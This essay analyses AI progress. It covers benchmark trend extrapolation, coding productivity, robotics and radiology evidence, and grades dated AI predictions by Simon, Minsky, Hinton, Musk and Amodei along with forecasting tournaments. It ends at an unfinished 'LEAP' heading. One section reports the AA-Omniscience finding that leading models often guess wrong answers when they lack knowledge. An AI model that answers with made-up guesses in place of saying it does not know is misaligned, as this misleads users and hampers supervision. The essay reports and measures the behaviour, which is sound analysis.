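| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result | 90% | 99% |
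|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Late 2028 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| MIT job tasks of about 90 minutes | 60%, spring 2024 | 70%, summer 2025 | Mid-2029 | 2036 |

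Each row extends a line through only two points, and the conditions of the first three measures changed between those points. The dates are so rough that OpenAI's longer tasks reach 99% before the shorter ones, which makes little sense. Still, 90% within about three years is a reasonable reading of all four trends. The remote-work score was 2.5% only recently, so today's 15.8% is not proof that AI is decades away from doing remote work.

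The 99% column is more relevant to the claim that AI will do everything. The last failures may also differ in kind from the earlier ones. An agent that fails because it can't operate a video editor may improve as soon as developers train it to use one, but nobody knows how quickly agents will learn to notice that a client's brief makes no sense.

### Guessing

People who don't know something at work can say so and ask, but some leading models still tend to guess. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model can't answer correctly and counts how often it gives a wrong answer anyway. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

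Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another knows 40 and guesses on 11% of the rest.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, guesses more | 80 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 13% |
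| Knows less, guesses less | 40 | 6.6 | 53.4 | 14% |

The first model's answers are slightly more trustworthy, even though it guesses over five times as often as the second when it lacks the answer. But the second model would be easier to supervise, because it flags most of the questions that a person needs to handle.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is good evidence that a leading company can nearly eliminate guessing on questions like these. In real work, an agent can also look up facts it doesn't remember. But there is no steady rate of improvement to extrapolate, and the differences between companies are larger than any trend. A Princeton study of 12 leading models released over 18 months found that their reliability had "barely budged" while their abilities rose rapidly, according to the newsletter of TinyFish, an AI company. Those models are older than the ones in the autumn tests, but the finding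 suggests that reliability won't automatically improve with test scores, so developers may have to work on it separately.

### More code than software

A worker can produce much more without the employer getting much more of what it wants. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of how AI affects programmers. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

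Both figures can be true because, as in AI research, faster coding speeds up only part of the work. If writing code used to take 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast but nothing else, the total time falls to

0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, and a team can produce 1 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3 times as many releases. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes. Coding activity is only a rough measure of speed, so this is an illustration and not an estimate of how programmers spend their time.

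The gap could close if AI takes over testing and review too, but nobody has measured how fast this is happening. Part of the gap may be a delay, since code that people write this year may reach users next year. Even if AI did every task behind a release, downloads might barely rise, because users have limited time for new programs. Low downloads are therefore better evidence against predictions of a productivity boom than against the claim that AI can do the work.

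### Physical work

None of these tests covers physical work, which high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour both include. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by the Stanford University institute HAI, concludes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places that nobody has arranged to suit them. A robot arm in a factory can weld the same joint thousands of times a day, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen must first locate the objects it needs to handle.

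The software that controls robots struggles with household chores even in simulation. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated chores whose results came out in December 2025, the winning program earned about 26% of the available points, including partial credit for unfinished chores. A real robot running the same program would probably have done worse, because it could also face problems such as slippery plates and failing motors.

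Driving is the main exception. Stanford HAI says that self-driving cars are now deployed on a mass scale, with promising early safety records. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same cities would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it used published crash data and described its method in a scientific journal. On that measure, the cars are superhuman compared with ordinary drivers.

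Waymo's history supports both sides. It shows that AI can surpass people at a dangerous physical task in places full of unpredictable strangers. But Google began the project in 2009, and the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. If plumbing, nursing and roofing each took 11 years, full automation would be very distant. Optimists reply that robots no longer need to start from nothing with each job, because one model trained on language, video and robot movements can learn many tasks, and AI can now help with the engineering. That may well make the next task quicker to learn than driving was, but general household and building work has no established trend comparable with those for software.

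### Why employment figures say little about ability

If AI could do whole jobs, the effect might be visible in employment, including on Upwork, the source of the Remote Labor Index's projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of more than 2.2 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang found that after ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' qualifications, work history and ratings became poorer predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one.

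AI can take work from people whose quality it can't match, so the fall doesn't mean that AI could do 7% of the work. The Remote Labor Index counts a project as a success only if the result is at least as good as a professional's, but a client may accept a worse logo if it's free. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for freelance projects related to AI, so the technology also creates demand for people on the same platform.

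Suppose AI lets an illustrator finish each picture in half the time, and the price falls by half. If clients then order twice as many pictures, illustrators work as many hours as before. If clients order only 20% more, the hours fall by 40%. AI is equally capable in both cases, so the difference in hours comes entirely from how many pictures clients order.

Employment can also fall before AI is able to do the work, since a manager who thinks AI will do a job next year may stop hiring this year. Legal barriers can keep people employed after AI is able to do their jobs. Anyone using a fall in hiring as evidence that AI can do whole jobs would have to show that AI is now doing the work of the people who weren't hired, and doing it as well as they would have.

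## Dated predictions by AI leaders whose deadlines have passed

AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The results show how well the people closest to the technology have judged its pace. Most of the famous predictions failed, but some came true after their deadlines, and popular accounts misquote several.

### How to grade a prediction

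Four rules make the grading fair:

1. Use the speaker's exact words, including any "probably".
2. Take the deadline from those words. If they give a range, the prediction fails only at the end of it.
3. Compare the words with the state of the world on that day.
4. If the event happened later, note that separately and leave the grade alone.

A case from mathematics shows why the last rule is useful. Late in 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked this one false. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. McLau was wrong about 2025, but anyone who dismissed the idea as absurd would have been further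 from the truth.

McLau's 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, while a forecast of 100% would have scored 1, the worst possible. Leaders seldom give a probability, so most of their predictions can only be marked true or false.

| Speaker and year | Prediction | Deadline | True by then? | Later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | No | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
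| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | No | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Mid-1990s | No | Arguable in 2026 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Not in 2021; on some scans by 2026 | – |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself across America | End of 2017 | No | About eight years late, under supervision |
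| Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | No | Not yet |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | No | Not at every task |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Not generally | At Anthropic, by mid-2026 |

### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a speech in 1957 that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist (2020) reprints a passage which said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". That prediction can't be graded because it has no deadline. But Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics found beautiful. In 1967 the best chess program played at the level of a club amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997,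 40 years after the speech.

Simon's most famous prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960 in a study of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder. The earlier date moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980, and the prediction was false in both years.

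Muehlhauser thinks the context makes the sentence less extreme, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage. The economics is sound. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or give 2 haircuts in an hour, and a person can process 5 invoices or give 1 haircut. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to give one haircut it could process 50 invoices, while a person could process only 5. So the person should cut hair and the machine should process invoices.

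This context shows that Simon did not expect mass unemployment, but it does not make his claim about ability any more accurate, since people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that are better at everything. His list of the jobs people would keep has held up much better. It included manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, may never have made the prediction he is best known for. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable. It misspells the name of the robot it describes, Shakey,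 and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction was false then. The claim about compartments of intellect looks much more reasonable in 2026, about three decades after the deadline.

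In the same article, Darrach wrote that experts expected economic planners to hand computers nearly complete control of the economy, and that the Defense Department might have to let machines direct military policy. The article gave no date for either.

### What Hinton said about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in the autumn of 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He said "People should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years". The fullest version of his remarks is on MRI Questions, a reference site on medical imaging.

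People often remember Hinton's statement as a forecast that the radiologist's job would disappear. A trainee doctor wrote in *The New Republic* that Hinton had predicted the doctor's job would be obsolete by now. Quiroz-Gutierrez's anniversary report in *Fortune*, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, opens in much the same way. Hinton's deadline applied only to how well AI would perform. But his coyote comparison and his advice both imply that the job was doomed, so the misreading is partly his fault. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had meant only the analysis of images.

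Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks might learn to see, but the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on the rest of their work, the law and the number of patients, and he had no special knowledge of those.

### The scans

Hinton was wrong at the first deadline, in autumn 2021. That September, a *BMJ* review by Karoline Freeman and colleagues covered 36 AI systems for breast screening that researchers had compared with radiologists. Thirty-four were less accurate than a single radiologist.

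The full results of the largest trial of AI in radiology came out in January 2026, shortly before the second deadline. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, sets out the main figures.

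| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row follows from the first two. For example, screening with AI found 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

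Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer surfaced before the next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the women were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. So most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced by the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

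The Swedish trial is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it does not test Hinton's prediction, because a radiologist read every scan. A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, comes closer. It tested Google's AI alone on 115,973 old mammograms from women whose health over the next 39 months was known. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, while the first radiologist to read each scan had caught 43.7%. (Both figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because they include cancers that appeared up to three years later.) The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women and the radiologist 95.2%, so the AI raised nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

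On that evidence, the AI found cancer better than a single radiologist but gave slightly more false alarms. British screening uses two readers, so the AI had not outperformed the whole service. When the researchers ran it on new scans at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate it because the images differed too much from the old ones.

Reading mammograms is also an unusually narrow task, since the reader is looking for one disease. Until recently most AI in radiology was just as narrow. In an essay that Gans cites, Deena Mousa explains that a radiologist would have needed dozens of separate models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. That changed in September 2026, when *Science* published *RADAR*, a paper describing a model from the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba and its partners. According to the paper, the model learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors'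 reports on them. It can recognise 146 findings in 18 parts of the body.

澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) ("First expert-level general medical-imaging AI appears in *Science*") reports a contest between the model and 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. The model's average performance was better than that of 23 radiologists, and the other three, all senior, did slightly better than the model. In a hospital, radiologists would also have used the patients' symptoms, history and blood tests.

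By the autumn of 2026, AI alone had matched or beaten most of the radiologists it was tested against on two important kinds of scan. The ten-year version of Hinton's prediction was partly right, though it would have looked much less accurate a year earlier.

### The job

Meanwhile the number of radiologists grew. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* puts the American total at 38,306 in 2022, about 12% more than in 2010. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimates growth of about 10% over the past ten years and describes a "huge shortage". Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco area is short of about 600 radiologic technologists, but they take the scans, and Hinton's prediction was about the doctors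 who read them.

One reason the job survived is that reading scans takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Gans. The rest goes on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and other work. In the Alibaba study, help from the AI cut the time per scan by 30.7%. If that held everywhere, it would save

0.307 × ⅓ ≈ 10%

of a radiologist's working time, so the same number of radiologists could handle about 11% more patients. A modest rise in demand would use that up, and an ageing population needs more scans every year. Even if AI did all the reading, each radiologist could handle only 50% more patients, because the other two-thirds of the work would remain.

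Payment rules and insurers' caution would also keep radiologists employed even if AI were better than all of them. America's two main public health programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Insurers are reluctant to cover fully automatic diagnosis, since one faulty model could harm thousands of patients.

American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped accepting trainees in 2016, new radiologists would have stopped qualifying around 2021. More than 1,000 qualify each year, so the country would now be missing at least 5,000, or about one in eight of its radiologists.

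Radiologists' survival is good evidence that narrow AI need not destroy a job, but much weaker evidence about general models. For nearly all of those ten years, radiologists faced narrow tools, and the payment rules kept a doctor in charge. Gans compares them to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival shows that the air is safe, and concludes that we should be more confident that AI won't displace people in other jobs. That comparison only works if the gas has reached the canary, and general models have only just arrived.

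Hinton has since said that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" instead of replacing them, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In a later conversation, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises, he said his timeline had been wrong by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years moves the deadline to about 2031.

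### Musk on cars and on AGI

In October 2016 Musk said he felt "pretty good" about the goal of having a Tesla drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla did not do it. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing the country without touching the controls, although he sat at the wheel ready to take over.

In April 2019 Musk said that "next year for sure" Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road. By the end of 2020 Tesla had built over a million cars, but none was a robotaxi, because every one needed a driver to watch the road. His rival Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, roughly when Musk had predicted robotaxis would arrive, but with far fewer than a million cars.

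His later promise that Tesla would have unsupervised robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 came closer, though Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) also counts it as a miss. Tesla launched the service that month, but with an employee in each car to supervise. It began giving some rides without an employee in the car in January 2026, about seven months late.

Musk made his prediction about AI in general in an April 2024 interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Many headlines shortened this to AGI by 2025 and left out "guess" and "probably".

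At the end of 2025, the prediction was false on any ordinary reading. AI had beaten nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. jessicata marks the prediction "mostly false", but adds that the models' uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. If "smarter" just means knowing more facts than any one person, the prediction had come true before Musk made it. A prediction this vague is hard to prove wrong, and little can be learned from its coming true.

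### Amodei on code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's code, he was plainly wrong. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated in *Science* that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub at the end of 2024. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, and Google's chief executive put the share at his company at over 30%. Keenable gives 25% to 30% as the typical public estimate for large companies.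 For his prediction to come true at these companies, the share would have had to triple in under six months.

Read most favourably, Amodei's prediction was about companies like his own. In October 2025 he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. A commenter on jessicata's page links to an analysis that disputes this even for Anthropic. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. If that was the range four months after the deadline, the company as a whole had probably not reached 90% on time, though some teams may have.

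In July 2026, METR noted an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If people were typing as much code as before, AI was writing the other seven-eighths, or 87.5%. People were probably typing less, which would make AI's share higher. So the claim probably became true at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, between four and ten months late. By December AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but nobody has shown that it writes 90% of the code everywhere.

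The answer also depends on what counts as writing code. Suppose that in one week AI produces 9,000 lines and a programmer types 1,000. AI has written 90% of the lines. If the programmer keeps only 2,000 of the AI's lines and all 1,000 of their own, AI has written 67% of the code the company uses. One commenter on jessicata's page assumed that Amodei meant lines of code, while jessicata thinks lines are the wrong measure and that code merged into companies' products comes closer.

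AI could write 90% of the merged code without doing 90% of a programmer's work. Amodei was answering a question about jobs, and listeners most often left out his caveat about specifying the task. As with radiologists, AI took over much of one task before it could do the whole job.

### Predictions that came true

Some leaders' predictions came true on time or early, but these get much less attention than the ones that failed. In August 2023 Amodei said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even to someone who talked to it for an hour. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes took the model for the human 73% of the time. These chats were much shorter than the hour Amodei described, but few people who used the models of summer 2026 would say that he was wrong.

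In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. He was extending METR's trend, so METR's 50% time horizon is the natural test. METR's very uncertain estimate for a model released in February 2026 was 12 hours. Counting back from November's 27 hours at one doubling every 3.6 months gives about 11 hours for the end of June. By either estimate the prediction came true on time, though the February model's time horizon at 80% success was only about an hour.

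Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that there would probably be world-class AI mathematicians within a year and world-class AI programmers within one or two. AI reached that level in programming early, at least in competitions. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, which no human team did. The evidence that AI had reached that level in mathematics became overwhelming in October 2026, with the news that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts". Schmidt's date for mathematicians was therefore either about right or a few months too early.

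OpenAI has also been too cautious. Late in 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. AI's mathematical discoveries in autumn 2026 were far more than very small, so the more significant discoveries came over a year early in at least one field. Altman had set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and that month OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. This is weaker evidence, since OpenAI chose the goal, did much of the work and judged the result.

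Some predictions by sceptics have also proved correct. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", that no computer would beat Levy at chess within ten years, and Levy won the bet. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage challenges by the end of that year. jessicata marks this prediction correct, although one commenter thought that a model available at the time could probably already meet the programming challenge.

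### Why lists of misses mislead

Keenable's list contains 44 failed predictions by 30 people, including six by Musk. It is useful for finding cases, but it can't show how often leaders are wrong, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. Forty-four failures would be 88% of 50 predictions but only about 9% of 500.

Some of its entries are also doubtful. It includes Levy because he lost later versions of his bet, although he won the original. It also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, because an early date he had called plausible has passed. His actual forecast, an even chance of AGI by 2028, has not come due. Keenable acknowledges both problems in its notes, but the total alone does not show them.

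Even a complete list of expired predictions would make forecasters look too optimistic, because the most optimistic forecasts expire first. Suppose that in 2016 five people predict the same event for 2020, 2024, 2028, 2032 and 2036, and it happens in 2029. In 2026 two of the dates have passed, and both were too early. When the event happens in 2029, it becomes clear that three of the five predictions were too early and two were too late.

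jessicata's list includes successes, so it is fairer. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that it grades, eight overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was right and one was partly right. This still suggests real over-optimism about the near term. But jessicata calls it a convenience sample and points out that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to be those who expect a lot from AI.

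Lists of successes are selective too. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes several people, including Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who staked their careers on AI about a decade ago, when he thought it a bad bet, and turned out to be right. Their success is good evidence that some insiders judged the direction correctly, but a career choice has no deadline, and Matthews chose people whose bets had paid off. The blog Cold Takes describes a wide search for systematic evidence of futurists' accuracy, which found very little. Nobody has a full list of AI leaders' predictions, so nobody can work out their overall success rate.

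### Whether deadlines recede

People often complain that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. The best test is whether one person's predicted wait gets shorter over time. The table shows this for Musk, Legg and the mathematician I. J. Good, an early theorist of machines that improve themselves.

| Speaker | Date of forecast | Target | Date given | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 | 20 years |
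| Good | 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| Good | 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | About 1994 | 24 years |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| Musk | June 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 at the latest | 18 months |
| Musk | August 2026 | "Anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 16 months |
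| Legg | About 2011 | Even chance of human-level AI | 2028 | 17 years |
| Legg | 2025 | Even chance of AGI | 2028 | 3 years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date by 16 years, so it was further away in 1970 than it had been in 1962. Musk has postponed his dates almost as fast as time has passed, and in more than two years the wait has shrunk by only about five months. His targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but his predictions have put them "about a year and a half away" since 2024, which gives little reason to trust his next date. According to Morris, however, Musk had expected AGI in 2029 before he brought the date forward in 2024.

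Legg has not changed his date. If the forecast fails, he will have been wrong once, after holding it for about 17 years.

The complaint applies less to the field as a whole than to Good or Musk. Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term prospect. In 1977 McCarthy said human-level AI could take anywhere from five to 500 years, a range so wide that his forecast could hardly be wrong. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules to do one narrow job. Since about 2020, the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed have mostly shifted to earlier dates.

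## The scored record of forecasters, and what they expect now

Forecasting tournaments and surveys leave a complete record, unlike AI leaders' predictions, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and count every answer. Trained forecasters and AI experts have erred differently from the leaders, usually expecting AI to reach given test results later than it did, sometimes by decades. They have both overestimated and underestimated its effects outside tests.

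### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

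| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But anyone who underestimated the pace of AI in general would have got all four wrong, so the table is closer to a record of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

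The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So a general distrust of new technology can't explain why they expected AI to progress so slowly.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. These rules suited the questions, many of which were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend. This somewhat supports the argument from measured trends, at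 least over two or three years.

### Milestones that came early

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about 32 milestones as well as about human-level AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers about half a year after ChatGPT came out. The 2016 respondents had done well. Six milestones had come earlier than their median date and six later, and the respondents had correctly picked 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay.

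The 2022 respondents, who answered the same questions, did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none later. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected a win at that level in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones within about three months of the survey, though the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

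The score of nine to nil exaggerates the bias. None of the respondents' median dates was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could yet be late when Alexander did his grading in 2023. A fairer test uses the dates by which respondents saw only a 10% chance of each milestone. If they were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have come by those dates, but eight did.

The largest error was in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. AI had done it by autumn 2026, so the forecasts were about 40 and 11 years too late.

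Alexander suspects that respondents, instead of estimating dates, give a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, and give the same number whenever someone asks. If they did only this, every date would have moved back by six years between the two surveys, and if they had stuck to their dates, none would have moved. The median milestone moved back by three years, so the truth seems to be about halfway between. The habit did no harm in 2016, when six years happened to be about right for many of the milestones, but it led to very bad forecasts in 2022, when several were only months away.

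The respondents were also poor at judging which tasks would be easy for AI. The order in which they expected it to reach the milestones had almost no correlation with the actual order. They expected the first milestone to be beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI still hadn't done when Alexander wrote.

### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

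| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
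| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results far better than those in the 2022 tournament did. Two of their median forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was badly wrong. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

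They were much worse at forecasting revenue. The survey gave them an old figure, and actual revenue had already risen to about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. The old figure therefore explains at most about a fifth of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. They overestimated the increase in public concern, forecasting a rise about nine times as large as the real one.

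The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

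The forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. One reason may be that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about how much the scores matter.

### Forecasts chosen by the forecaster

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The success rate rises to 57% if each partly correct prediction counts as half. The latest set did worse than usual, with two of ten correct and five partly correct.

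The wrong predictions were mostly too early. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. That happened, but after the deadline. Up to the 2024 edition, the report did best on what AI companies would do (75%, with half credit) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each).

The report is a self-assessment, though it gives a reason for each verdict. It gives no probabilities for the forecasts, so nobody can check their calibration. A 48% success rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

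When forecasts in the State of AI Report are wrong, they usually predict events too early, but forecasts in the 2022 tournament were too late. This is probably partly because of who picks the questions. An author who needs ten interesting predictions will pick striking events that might happen soon. Tournament forecasters all get the same questions, including many that nobody would have chosen for a headline.

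### LEAP

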